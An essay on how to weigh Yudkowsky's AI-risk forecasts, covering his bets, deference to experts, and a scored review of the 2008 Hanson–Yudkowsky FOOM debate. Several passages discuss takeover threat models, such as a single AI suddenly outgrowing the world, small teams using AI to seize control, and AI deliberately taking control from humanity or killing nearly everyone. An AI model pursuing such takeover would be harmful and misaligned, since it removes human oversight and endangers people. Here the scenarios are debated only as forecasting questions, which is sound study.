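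A newcomer who had followed Jotto999's advice and trusted the people with good scores would therefore have expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. These misses aren't independent, because the speed of AI progress affects nearly all of them, so a dozen wrong answers may reflect only one or two mistakes. But Todd could find and measure the error only because people had written down numbers. Nobody can check Yudkowsky's expectations this way, because although he may well have expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, he left no figures to compare with theirs.

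### The charge of a double standard

When Garfinkel's list of failed predictions appeared in June, Jotto999 shared it on Twitter. Bensinger objected that Jotto999 had insisted Yudkowsky's informal successes didn't make a track record, but was now promoting a list of equally informal failures as though they did. Bensinger had never liked this narrow use of the term. It would exclude both the chemist Linus Pauling's discoveries and his bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C from his track record, because he hadn't expressed either as probabilities.

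Jotto999 agreed that Garfinkel's post was not a forecasting record either, but thought it was fair to point out things Yudkowsky had said that looked wrong, and would do the same to any pundit. Jotto999's reason was that Yudkowsky kept telling people he anticipated events well while making his forecasts impossible to score.

This answers part of the charge. If somebody cites informal successes as evidence of skill, a critic can cite informal failures in reply, and the two may cancel out. A reader who accepts the post's four requirements then has no verdict on Yudkowsky's forecasting, so that reader can't say the failures prove he is a bad forecaster. Anyone who took the shared list as proof of that was applying two standards. Garfinkel wasn't, because he had never adopted the strict definition. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* openly counts informal claims and warns that it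 isn't a balanced overview.

Some of the failures were also more formal than the successes. Yudkowsky's guess of nanotechnology by 2010 had a deadline that visibly passed, while his remark about Metaculus had no deadline of its own. Jotto999 later described the evidence as a spectrum, with bets worth less than a long series of scored forecasts but more than nothing. This is more sensible than the post's sharp distinction, and it gives a critic reason to put more weight on a missed date than on a vague success.

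Bensinger and Jotto999 then differed mainly over how much proper forecasts would add. Bensinger guessed that a hundred scored predictions about AI benchmarks from each influential thinker would provide 1% to 10% of the evidence about how well they reasoned about AGI, and certainly not 90%. He would change his mind if someone predicted AI progress accurately for years, because he and Yudkowsky both believed nobody could do this.

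### Yudkowsky's bets

LessWrong's *Bets Registry*, a public list of wagers between members, contained two settled bets by Yudkowsky in 2022. He had lost both.

| Yudkowsky's side of the bet | Stakes | What accepting it implies |
|---|---|---|
| No conclusive evidence of the Higgs boson in a 2014 physics review | $25 at even odds | He gave this more than 50% |
| His Harry Potter novel wins a Hugo Award for Best Novel in 2013–2017 | His $5 against Gwern's $100 | He gave this more than about 5% |

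Neither bet was about AI. The first loss is modest evidence against him, since he must have thought the missing particle more likely than not. The second is almost no evidence, because at odds of 20 to 1 the bet was worth taking even if he thought the novel had only a 10% chance and expected to lose.

Two more of Yudkowsky's bets were open. One, with a member called MixedNuts, is about whether the Earth and ordinary human life will still exist in their current form in 2112. In the other, made in 2008, a member called Unknown paid Yudkowsky $10. In return, Yudkowsky will owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody builds a superintelligent AI with no attention to safety and the world doesn't end. Ignoring interest, this was a good deal for him if he gave that outcome less than a 1% chance. It is his most relevant bet, but it can visibly resolve only if he loses.

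The registry omits Yudkowsky's $100 bet with Caplan, at even odds, on whether the world will end before 2030. A commenter under Jotto999's post concluded that nobody can infer much about confidence from that bet, because bets on the apocalypse don't work like ordinary ones. The registry also omits Yudkowsky's bet against the speed of AlphaGo's improvement, which he had admitted losing. Metaculus keeps a page for Yudkowsky's public predictions, but none had resolved.

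Very little has changed since the post appeared. The *Bets Registry*, edited by gwern, Yudkowsky and colleagues, was last updated the next day, 21 May 2022. Metaculus' *Eliezer Yudkowsky* page still lists no resolved questions. The main addition to Yudkowsky's record is a bet with Christiano, which he won when AI reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Others have begun grading public claims about AI without waiting for forecasters to register them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 predictions by September 2026, and only the one about the Olympiad had come true. But the site chooses the most prominent predictions and marks them as hits or misses, so its 20% success rate measures anyone's calibration no better than Garfinkel's six examples did.

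In a later review of Jotto999's post, the commenter Davidmanheim agreed that people should stop treating expertise as enough reason to believe a forecast. But he thought the post focused far too much on Yudkowsky, because relatively few others in the community had a significant forecasting record either.

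## The case for weighing arguments instead of people

If hardly anyone has a forecasting record worth consulting, a reader can examine people's arguments instead of comparing the people. Yudkowsky defended this approach in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), long before anyone listed his failed predictions. He argues that someone who fully understands an argument learns very little more from knowing who made it.

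### Checking a proof

Suppose a famous mathematician and an unknown student each announce a surprising theorem. Before reading either proof, one might give the mathematician a 90% chance of being right and the student 10%. If both proofs turn out to be sound, both theorems are true, and the difference in reputation no longer matters.

The technical term for this is screening off. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. Someone who knows the sprinkler is running should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night should not change that estimate, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

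Yudkowsky thinks truth, argument and expert opinion form a similar chain. True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and experts come to believe the claims because they have seen the arguments. So for anyone who knows the argument,

P(true, given the argument and the expert's belief) = P(true, given the argument)

A track record is evidence about how reliably an expert's beliefs follow good arguments. That evidence is very useful to readers who know only what the expert believes, but it adds almost nothing once they have the argument and can judge it themselves.

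A lot depends on how well readers can judge an argument. Suppose a reader always accepts a sound proof but misses the flaw in some unsound ones. The table gives the chance that a proof this reader accepts is sound.

| Unsound proofs the reader fails to catch | The mathematician's proof | The student's proof |
|---|---|---|
| All of them (no real check) | 90% | 10% |
| Half | 95% | 18% |
| 1 in 20 | 99% | 69% |
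| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99% |

If a reader checks a proof very carefully, the author's reputation hardly matters. But a reader who misses half of all flaws should still think the mathematician's proof is about five times as likely to be sound as the student's.

Yudkowsky concedes much of this. He writes that technical arguments are "just impressive noises" to a reader who can't follow them. Even a capable reader may not know of counterevidence that a good authority would have considered, or may lack intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. Yudkowsky would therefore trust a statement about probability slightly more from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who had fifty more years of experience, than from himself. But he also found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and the algebra was enough to show that Jaynes was wrong.

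In the comments on *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Hanson pointed out that people rarely publish their full technical case, and that the arguments they do give are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky replied that people generally trust authority too much when they could partly evaluate the arguments, so they should rely on arguments wherever they can. He made an exception for global warming because he thought there were so many relevant observations that anyone who tried to check the evidence would do even worse than someone trying to choose the right authority. There is much less data about AI risk, but few newcomers could check all the arguments, so his exception may well cover them too.

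### Christiano's two lists

Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* applied this approach to Yudkowsky. It lists numbered points of agreement with Yudkowsky's position, then points of disagreement. Christiano agrees, for instance, that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity, and that many alignment projects don't address the main difficulties. Yudkowsky's old forecasts about nanotechnology can't show whether either claim is true.

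One disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano is about learning from mistakes. Yudkowsky argued that humanity must align a dangerously powerful AI on the first critical try, because a failure would leave nobody alive to try again. Christiano accepts this but argues that researchers can still learn a great deal beforehand from experiments and failures with weaker systems.

Another is about evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, yet people use contraception, and Yudkowsky took this as a warning that training an AI towards a goal may not make it want that goal. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a closer comparison, because developers can deliberately shape training. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and accept correction would quite likely turn out that way, at least across the range of behaviour people show today. He considers this only a reason to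 be less sure of Yudkowsky's conclusion.

Some readers preferred this to a critique of Yudkowsky's record, and it has clear advantages for anyone who can follow it. A reader can accept what Yudkowsky says about the first critical try and reject what he says about evolution, whereas deferring to him less discounts both claims equally. The result doesn't depend on which old predictions a critic chose. Yudkowsky can also answer Christiano by defending the comparison with evolution, whereas he can't change what he wrote in 1999.

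However, Christiano states most of his disagreements with little supporting argument. A specialist can often fill in the reasons, but a newcomer sees two respected researchers assert opposite things and may end up asking which of them is usually right. The lists also don't produce a probability. A reader could agree with Christiano on every point and still not know whether to put the risk of extinction at 10% or 40%. Choosing a number requires weighing all the points together, and nobody can check that judgement line by line.

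### How borrowed beliefs spread

Arguments are also worth examining when the person making them is very reliable. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work at MIRI, argues in *Dangers of deference* (2022) that people who borrow a conclusion without the reasoning behind it can't tell which new evidence should change their minds. If many members of a group are going to defer anyway, they have little reason to look for evidence, so the group learns less. Its members make the same mistakes and leave the same possibilities unexplored. They may even copy beliefs their leader doesn't hold, having guessed them from what the leader does in public. These problems get worse when people choose to follow whoever already has the most followers.

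The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, had already worked out how much a follower's agreement is worth. If a leader and a second person both believe a claim, the Bayes factor in its favour is

(P(leader believes it, if true) ÷ P(leader believes it, if false)) × (P(second person agrees with the leader, if true) ÷ P(second person agrees with the leader, if false))

Suppose the leader is three times as likely to believe the claim if it is true as if it is false, so the leader's belief multiplies the odds that it is true by 3. A disciple who always agrees leaves that factor at 3, because 1 ÷ 1 is 1. A disciple who agrees 80% of the time, whether or not the leader is right, also adds nothing, because 0.8 ÷ 0.8 is 1. But a colleague who agrees 80% of the time when the leader is right and only 40% of the time when the leader is wrong doubles the factor to 6. This colleague's agreement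 is evidence even if the colleague first heard the idea from the leader, because the colleague would probably have objected if the idea had been wrong.

Choosing leaders by their track records doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round, interprets the result with a varying amount of error, and can see everyone's complete prediction record, scored with the Brier formula. In one version they learn only from their own tosses, while in the other most also move their beliefs towards those of the scientists with the best records.

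Averaged over 600 runs, the scientists who listened to the best performers ended up less accurate than those who worked alone. The community also became much worse at recognising which of its members had accurate beliefs. After a few tosses, some scientists have excellent records through luck, and the others move towards the lucky scientists' opinions. By the time the records are long enough to be informative, everyone believes nearly the same thing, so further tosses hardly distinguish them. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for fifty tosses before listening to anyone, and modestly when half of them chose their informants at random.

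This is a very simple model, and Huang notes that a similar one, in which people learn more slowly whom to trust, gives much better results. The danger is therefore trusting short records too soon. AI risk researchers each have few settled predictions, so anyone ranking them now runs that risk.

One commenter on *Dangers of deference* thought that delegating beliefs saves a huge amount of effort and is probably more accurate, provided people delegate to mainstream thinkers and not to contrarians. On AI risk, this advice would have worked badly in 2010 if Kokotajlo is right that most people then thought AGI was far away. Another commenter suggested that researchers should defer about what is worth investigating and then judge it for themselves. They would note a surprising view from someone they trust and look into it before adopting it. A thinker with a good track record could then gain more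 readers without gaining automatic agreement. Benson-Tilsen's own advice resembles Ngo's parliament of worldviews, with a substantial share of the votes reserved for what people can see for themselves.

### Admitting to deference

Benson-Tilsen returned to the subject in *The problem of graceful deference* in November 2025. He accepts that nobody can become an expert on everything, and wants people to say openly when they are deferring. In about 2016, he would explain why he worked on decision theory with a long argument about how it might help people set an AI's values. He wishes he had said "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and added that it seemed interesting and that he knew some mathematics.

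Benson-Tilsen considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject, but still thinks deference to him did damage. He thinks the field put too much effort into technical research and too little into convincing everyone not to build AGI. If people had said they were deferring to Yudkowsky, critics could have argued with his reasons instead of with what looked like a general consensus. Benson-Tilsen suspected that the same thing was happening in 2025 with the common assumption that AGI was less than a decade away.

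*Tools for deferring gracefully*, posted on 13 November, turns this into a set of habits. People should say where they got an idea, and give their own probability before adjusting it towards anyone else's. If someone challenges a belief they took from Carol, they can name her as the source and invite the challenger to refute her. They can also say what would make them stop trusting her, such as a visible error in her work. They can often fall back on a weaker claim that they can defend on their own. For example, a student who can't tell whether the risk from AI is 5% or 99% may still be able to argue that it is high enough to deserve research.

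The computer engineer Wei Dai, replying to the first post, disagreed that deferring to Yudkowsky had been unavoidable. He thought several of Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes were obvious at the time, and said he had argued against them then. One was the belief that a small team could win the race to build AI while also making it safe. Dai thought people planning to spend their careers on AI risk could have studied these questions first. Benson-Tilsen answered that any one of the questions could take a whole career, and that he had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer.

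Dai also held Yudkowsky largely responsible for the excessive deference, because Yudkowsky wrote so confidently and didn't explicitly push back against it. But Garfinkel credits Yudkowsky with often warning people not to defer too much. They may both be right, since a writer's confident tone can make checking the arguments seem unnecessary even when he tells readers to do it, and a general warning about authority is weaker than telling his own admirers to stop deferring to him.

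A former student of Benson-Tilsen's raised the more practical difficulty that people can notice they are deferring, dislike it, and carry on because colleagues and grantmakers reward agreement. Anyone who openly disagrees must be ready to defend an entire position from scratch to whoever asks, which nobody demands of those who go along with the consensus. One person conceded in reply that many of the tools stop working if only one person uses them.

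### Goldman's novice

Knowing that a belief came from Carol doesn't tell a newcomer whether Carol is right, and *Tools for deferring gracefully* leaves open how to choose whom to defer to. A partial solution, which the note *Epistemic deference* also recommends, is to pick a random part of someone's argument and check it thoroughly. If a reader checks five steps of a twenty-step argument and four of the twenty are faulty, the reader has about a 72% chance of finding at least one faulty step. If only one is faulty, the chance falls to 25%, although one bad step may be enough to ruin the conclusion. Spot checks are therefore more likely to expose a careless thinker than to catch a careful thinker's single fatal mistake.

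Novices can also be wrong about how much they understand. A commenter who returned to *Argument Screens Off Authority* in 2024 had listened to many popular cranks and found that they explained themselves better than most experts do. Their audiences believe they can follow the technical points, and so trust the experts too little. Another commenter, writing under *The problem of graceful deference*, imagined Charlie Brown with a computer-checked proof that Lucy won't pull the football away this time. Leading experts have found no flaws in the proof, but he would still be wise not to kick, because Lucy's record is evidence that it has left something out, even if nobody can say what.

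Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use when two apparent experts disagree and the novice can't judge the subject directly. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy examines all five and argues that in a lasting dispute, only an expert can use any of them properly.

| Evidence open to a novice (Goldman) | Why it may fail (Levy) |
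|---|---|
| The arguments, including which expert can answer the other's points | A practised debater can outshine a real expert |
| How many other experts agree | Only an expert can tell whether they depend on each other too much |
| Credentials and appraisals by other experts | The novice must then decide which appraisers to trust |
| Interests and biases | Each side accuses the other of having them |
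| Past track record | The two sides dispute what counts as a success |

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can check them even when only experts could have made the predictions, because a question can be hard to answer at one time and easy at another. In 2000, only someone who knew astronomy could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If someone gets many such predictions right, novices who know no astronomy can conclude that this person knows something they don't. Luck is an even less likely explanation when there were countless possible answers, as when engineers had to find a series of steps that would land a spacecraft on the Moon.

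Goldman admits that novices can seldom look up such a record, and a juror in a trial cannot. Levy doubts that looking it up would help much, because a dispute that a clear record could settle would usually be over already. He thinks people mostly use the five tests to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts Yudkowsky or one of his critics will tend to trust the people that person praises, so the tests work well only for those who started with good sources.

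Some claims in AI risk are like the prediction of an eclipse. Few people can say in advance whether an AI will pass a certain mathematics exam by a certain year, but anyone can look up the result afterwards. A researcher could be right about every exam and still be wrong about the danger, because predicting what AI will be able to do takes different knowledge from predicting whether it will turn on its makers. An astronomer, by contrast, uses the same theory to predict one eclipse and the next.

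The claim people most want to test, that AI could cause a catastrophe, may never be easy to check, even if humanity survives. Levy points out that a driver can tell whether new brake pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, if developers take expensive precautions and no catastrophe follows, the public will find it hard to tell whether the precautions worked or there was never any danger.

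Some questions bear more directly on extinction risk than exam results do, and can still be tested. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how much researchers can learn from weaker systems, so each could predict whether a safety method that works on this year's models will still work on models two years later. Specialists would have to design the test, and might argue about what the result meant for far more powerful systems, but a novice could at least see whose prediction came true.

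## Who predicted better in the 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Yudkowsky has cited the debate as a success, while Garfinkel put Yudkowsky's side of it on a list of failures. They disagree even though the debate should be one of the easier parts of Yudkowsky's record to check, since he and Hanson made opposing claims in writing and more than fifteen years of AI progress have followed. Both could find support for their verdicts because the debate covered many smaller claims, and its main question is still open.

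### What they disagreed about

The exchange fills more than 700 pages of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects their 2008 blog posts, a transcript of their June 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street, and some later essays. Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that hardly any development had ever been as important or as risky, and that somebody should work on making it friendly. They disagreed about whether a single AI might suddenly "change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful" and outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson put the chance below 1%, and Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

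Hanson based his doubts on the history of innovation. He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself, and repeats this until it can take over the world economy. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted the team to build tools that would help it build better tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that "most tools require lots more than a few key insights to be effective", since thousands of small improvements have to accumulate among the people who build and use them. He also noted that growth had suddenly become much faster three times, with the first humans, the first farmers and the first factories. The gains had spread more evenly each time,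 mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily.

Yudkowsky thought the rise of AI should be compared to the rise of humans, not to farming or industry. He thought humans had left chimpanzees behind because of a better brain design, and he expected a few deep insights to put one AI similarly far ahead. At Jane Street, Hanson compared intelligence to whatever makes New York a good city, which is thousands of little things in no particular place. Yudkowsky compared it to a car, which somebody can design and build. Most of their other disagreements follow from this one, since a small group might get far ahead of everyone else if intelligence is like a car, but not if it is like a city.

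The speed of the takeoff mattered less to the debate than the name FOOM suggests. Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario as taking about a week and objected that the AI's capability would have to double some sixty times. Yudkowsky answered that the AI might first need some years to reach a critical point, and wrote that a FOOM lasting two years "will still carry the weight of the argument". A processor running at two billion cycles a second completes about 10¹⁷ steps in two years, so a period that seems short to people may be very long for a machine. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could stay secret for two years. So the fact that no AI has taken off within days doesn't settle the debate.

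The Jane Street audience began with 45 people on Yudkowsky's side and 40 on Hanson's, and ended with 32 and 33. The main change was that 20 fewer people took a side. Hanson counted the result as a win but thought it was probably weak evidence about him, since contrarians usually win such debates.

Even a definite answer to the main question might not show that one man predicted much better than the other. Suppose Yudkowsky gave a sudden local takeoff exactly 10% and Hanson gave it 1%. If it happens, the Bayes factor is 10 in Yudkowsky's favour. If advanced AI arrives without one, the factor is 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or only 1.1 in Hanson's favour. If Yudkowsky's real figure was 50%, that second factor would be about 2. Learning more than this from the debate requires scoring the smaller claims they made.

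### Scoring a single text

In 2023, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn compared the two men's predictions in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Garfinkel had picked examples from across Yudkowsky's career, but 1a3orn used only the book of the debate, which left less room for choosing flattering or embarrassing predictions and allowed each man to be judged against the other. 1a3orn left out topics such as distant galactic civilisations and scored only claims on which strong evidence had arrived since 2008. For each claim, 1a3orn asked whether someone who had believed Hanson would have been more or less surprised by what followed than someone who had believed Yudkowsky.

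This method works like a Bayes factor without the numbers. It suits a text that contains few probabilities, and it can handle claims that events never fully refute. The drawback is that a reader's surprise depends on what the reader thought the claim meant. 1a3orn admitted to skimming some passages and thought the most likely serious mistake was missing an important statement, rather than badly misjudging one.

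### Two calls for Yudkowsky

Hanson praised the "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" of Cyc, a project to build an AI by entering facts by hand. He thought AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little, so people should type in knowledge until the systems could read for themselves. Yudkowsky thought Cyc might understand a little arithmetic but that "the rest of Cyc is bogus", because storing sentences about the world doesn't give a computer any knowledge of it. 1a3orn judged that Yudkowsky clearly predicted better here. Cyc's owner still has customers, but today's leading AI systems don't use its database and far surpass it.

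Zack M. Davis, commenting on Jotto999's post, had already found a clearer example of the same mistake. Hanson had predicted that AI able to use Cyc would be feasible well before AI able to use ordinary human writing, but language models learned from ordinary writing without Cyc. Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Davis thought the success of language models was probably evidence against that claim too.

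The other point for Yudkowsky concerned whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a copy of it on a computer. Hanson thought emulations were slightly more likely to arrive than AI designed by people, while Yudkowsky expected designed AI to come first. By 2023 designed AI looked well on its way, and emulation seemed as distant as it had in 2008. But both men had stressed how unsure they were about timing (in Yudkowsky's words, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either"), so 1a3orn counted this as only a small gain for Yudkowsky.

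### Three calls for Hanson

Hanson expected AI systems to share what they had learned, which would make it harder for one of them to get far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky thought sharing would be very difficult. He argued that even if two AIs with the same design both saw an apple and formed their own concepts of it, "their thoughts are effectively written in a different language." He also noted that the AI projects of 2008 had little in common. Hanson answered that new technologies usually start out "in a dizzying variety of styles" and then converge on one that works.

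AI did converge, first on neural networks and then largely on one type, the transformer. Engineers routinely take what one network has learned and build on it in another. They have attached image systems to language models, and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging the numbers inside them. 1a3orn called Hanson the clear winner.

Several commenters disagreed with 1a3orn more on this call than on any other. One had expected the opposite verdict, since two separately trained language models can't simply swap knowledge. Another thought developers mostly discard old systems and retrain from scratch, which would have astonished anyone who believed Hanson. Others replied that researchers had merged language models too, and that hobbyists were improving small models by training them on GPT-4's output. The critics answered that merging works only if the models share their early training, which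 rules out most pairs. Hanson was right that designs would converge. Whether he was right about sharing depends on whether the claim covers people copying from one AI to another or only AIs trading with each other. Yudkowsky had been writing mainly about AIs trading with each other.

Hanson also expected improvements to spread from one project to another. Yudkowsky argued that if AI projects remained as different from one another as they were in 2008, an AI's improvements to itself "will definitely stay put, not spread". By 2011 he accepted that chess programs had benefited from shared techniques, but he kept his general position. 1a3orn thought Hanson was entirely correct, because a better transformer helps with speech, images and text, and so many discoveries are useful elsewhere that some people who worry about AI want to keep all the research secret. One commenter thought 1a3orn had misread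 Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky's argument was about an AI rewriting its own code and the improvements 1a3orn cited had come from human researchers.

The most important of the three is about computing power. Yudkowsky wrote, "I expect AI to be mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware." He roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Hanson wrote less about this, but expected future superintelligences to get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources".

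The modern boom in AI dates from AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012. Its makers wrote it to run on graphics chips, so they could train a much larger network than before in about a week. According to 1a3orn, the computing power used for training then doubled every six months until 2020, which is sixteen doublings, or a factor of about 65,000. Someone who believed Yudkowsky wouldn't have expected researchers to need nearly this much computing power.

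One of Yudkowsky's defenders thought that today's research papers would have helped people in 2008 more than today's best chips. Another pointed out that a laptop can run a good language model once somebody else has trained it. 1a3orn answered that the models that fit on a laptop were much less capable than the big ones and, unlike a person, couldn't keep learning. Yudkowsky has attributed the huge spending on computers to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers", which 1a3orn paraphrased as everyone being too stupid to program a human-level AI on a 2008 computer.

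Yudkowsky may be right that an old desktop could run a human-level mind, since nobody has proved otherwise. But his low estimate of the computing power needed led him to expect that a small team with ordinary machines might build the first human-level AI. Even if the estimate is right, it gave his readers the wrong idea of how AI would develop over the following decade.

### Claims that resist a verdict

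1a3orn put two more disputes in a separate group because the answer depended too much on how one read them.

Hanson thought an AI would need much of civilisation's accumulated knowledge, while Yudkowsky thought a good enough design could do without most of it. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level at Go without studying any human games. Yudkowsky summed up his view as "human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and said events had borne it out. Hanson called the result very weak evidence, since he had always allowed that a narrow tool might improve quickly this way. Later language models, which are far more general, depended on enormous amounts of human writing. 1a3orn leaned slightly towards Hanson, provided that language models are a better guide to future AI than Go programs are, and one commenter would have given Hanson the point outright.

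But language models don't fit Hanson's expectations very well either. He was right that human knowledge would matter, but AI acquired it by the route he had called fantasy. Yudkowsky wrote in December 2008 that an AI could learn from a few programmers and later from "a huge pool of e-data", which sounds a lot like training on the internet. But he also said that a well-designed mind would need less data than a person does, and language models are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

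The other unclear case is an argument that Yudkowsky recalled long after the debate. He said he had told Hanson that people design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex", which suggested that one fairly simple system could learn many skills. He thought GPT-3 had proved him more right than he had expected. 1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument. Yudkowsky had said there that a human-level AI would be able to learn many different jobs, but that is a claim about the breadth of its abilities, not the simplicity of its design.

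The book does contain a disagreement about insights. Yudkowsky thought the AI of the time was about ten insights away from human level, or perhaps only one or two important ones. Hanson thought that "powerful architectural insights are quite rare" and that progress would come from many small refinements. 1a3orn thought Hanson did better on this point, citing OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's description of GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3. A commenter objected that the idea behind the transformer was very simple and that GPT-4 was mostly GPT-3 with much more computing power. The commenter predicted that somebody would match GPT-4 within two or three years with simple code and at most two new insights. 1a3orn admitted being confused, and suspected that Hanson and Yudkowsky had been too.

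1a3orn thought Hanson had done a little better. A reader could argue for anything from a tie to a large win for Hanson, but 1a3orn thought it would be odd to give Cyc as much weight as computing power. 1a3orn also credited Hanson's method of preferring concepts that had already helped economists make successful predictions. Using those concepts, Hanson expected AI designs to converge and improvements to spread. Yudkowsky had reasoned about computing power from human evolution and skull size, and had mostly been wrong.

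A commenter who revisited the review when LessWrong was choosing its best posts of 2023 argued more harshly that astrologers are good at writing things that later seem to have come true, which is a different skill from forecasting. The commenter added that if people still argue over how a prediction turned out once its time has passed, it may have been astrology rather than forecasting from the start.

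A narrow win for Hanson also doesn't establish which estimate of extinction risk to adopt. 1a3orn wrote that Hanson put the chance of AI doom below 1% and Yudkowsky put it above 99%. A commenter recalled Hanson giving about a 30% chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI. Others noted that Hanson seems untroubled by some futures that Yudkowsky would call doom, such as AIs replacing humanity and settling the stars. A reader who trusted Hanson would still need to find out what his estimate measured.

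### Other readers of the same debate

A year before the review, Christiano and Kokotajlo had compared Hanson and Yudkowsky in the comments on Jotto999's post. In Yudkowsky's favour, Kokotajlo said that emulations were unlikely to come first and that AGI was unlikely to be a collection of specialised parts from different subcontractors, "like an f-35 fighter jet". He also said that AGI looked likely to arrive in the 2020s or 2030s instead of the 2060s or 2070s, and that it was clearly going to be important.

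Christiano agreed with much of this and was especially critical of Hanson's timelines. Hanson had once estimated that human-level AI was about 300 years away, partly by asking experts how far their own fields had come in the past 20 years. One expert answered that AI had come 5% of the way to human-level analogical reasoning in that time, which implies 400 years in all at a steady pace. In 2022 Christiano gave one of OpenAI's language models ten of the letter puzzles from this expert's research, and it solved nine. This limits how much credit Hanson's method of consulting people with long experience deserves, because it also produced his worst forecast.

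But Christiano thought Yudkowsky had done badly on other questions of similar importance. Yudkowsky had argued that the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a chimpanzee and a person, so an AI should pass through the human range quickly. Christiano thought AI systems were spending much longer at a mediocre level than this implied. Above all, he thought the idea of a handful of people using AI to take over the world had become even more "improbable and crazy" since 2008.

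Kokotajlo conceded that Hanson did better on these points, and said the verdict depended on how heavily one weighted them. Christiano had provided some of the best evidence against Yudkowsky, but he replied that on the 2008 disagreements as a whole, "Eliezer's view overall seems better than Robin's." Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, also thought Hanson's ideas seemed a bit weird by then.

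### Small teams and large companies

Habryka disputed Christiano's point about the handful of people. As he remembered it, OpenAI had about 30 employees when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3, and he guessed that the best nine could have done the work at 80% of the speed. He also argued that small software teams quite often beat organisations a hundred times their size, and that a few million dollars for computers isn't hard to find in the technology industry.

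Christiano agreed that fewer than ten people had made GPT-2, but replied that GPT-2 was nowhere near taking over the world. Newer projects needed more people, billions of dollars and enormous computing contracts. Many laboratories had roughly equal methods and differed mainly in how much they were willing to spend. He thought a start-up using AI to make its programmers three times as productive would look more like Hanson's story than Yudkowsky's, especially since the makers of such tools were selling them to everyone.

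Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about what taking over the world would involve. Christiano pictured a company worth $10 trillion growing to $300 trillion, his stand-in for the whole world economy. Habryka expected humanity to be extinct before any company got that large, because an AI could kill nearly everyone with few resources, without first outproducing them. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky's scenario in the debate was specifically about an AI that gets so good at research that it soon builds more than everyone else combined. Christiano seems right about what Yudkowsky's scenario was, but Habryka's would matter more to somebody worried about survival, and nobody would see it coming in economic statistics.

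Ten months later, Davis counted 290 distinct names on OpenAI's published list of contributors to GPT-4. Some worked in areas such as law or product management, but even without them the number was far above nine. Habryka accepted this as "definitely counterevidence" and said he had become less confident in small teams over the previous year. He still expected plenty of small groups to stay within about a year of the leaders, and thought AI coding tools might soon let a well-organised one overtake them.

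This part of the argument was more productive than most because Habryka had made a claim about team sizes that a later list could contradict. Christiano had complained earlier that such discussions were unproductive without real predictions, and Habryka had agreed to look for some.

### How the choice of topics picks the winner

These readers all agreed about most of what had happened. A simple tally shows that they reached different verdicts largely because they counted different things.

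| Topics counted, one point each | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| 1a3orn's five clearer calls | 2 | 3 |
| The same, with the two calls on sharing treated as one | 2 | 2 |
| Adding early arrival and general-purpose design | 4 | 2 |
| Adding the size of projects and the value of human knowledge | 4 | 4 |

1a3orn remarked that the two predictions about sharing mirror each other, since the convergence of AI designs helps explain both. If they count as one, Hanson's lead disappears. A commenter on the review thought Yudkowsky had clearly done better on short timelines and general-purpose AI, which 1a3orn hadn't scored as separate topics. The commenter thought Hanson had done better on the importance of computing power, large investments and big projects that sell their products to the world.

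Using a single text therefore prevented one kind of cherry-picking, but someone still had to choose how to divide 700 pages into topics. A hostile reader could also have added Yudkowsky's dismissal of neural networks. In a December 2008 post, he recalled being asked whether he was using them to build AI and answering, "I think emphatically not." He was explaining that people should understand the AI they build, which is advice rather than a forecast, but anyone who took it as a hint about which method would succeed would have been badly misled.

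The weights should depend on what a reader wants to know, so no single total will suit every reader. For a student deciding in 2010 whether to pursue a career in AI, the most important question was whether AI would arrive in their lifetime, and Yudkowsky was the better guide to that. A government official deciding in 2022 whether to monitor basements or data centres would have done better to rely on Hanson.

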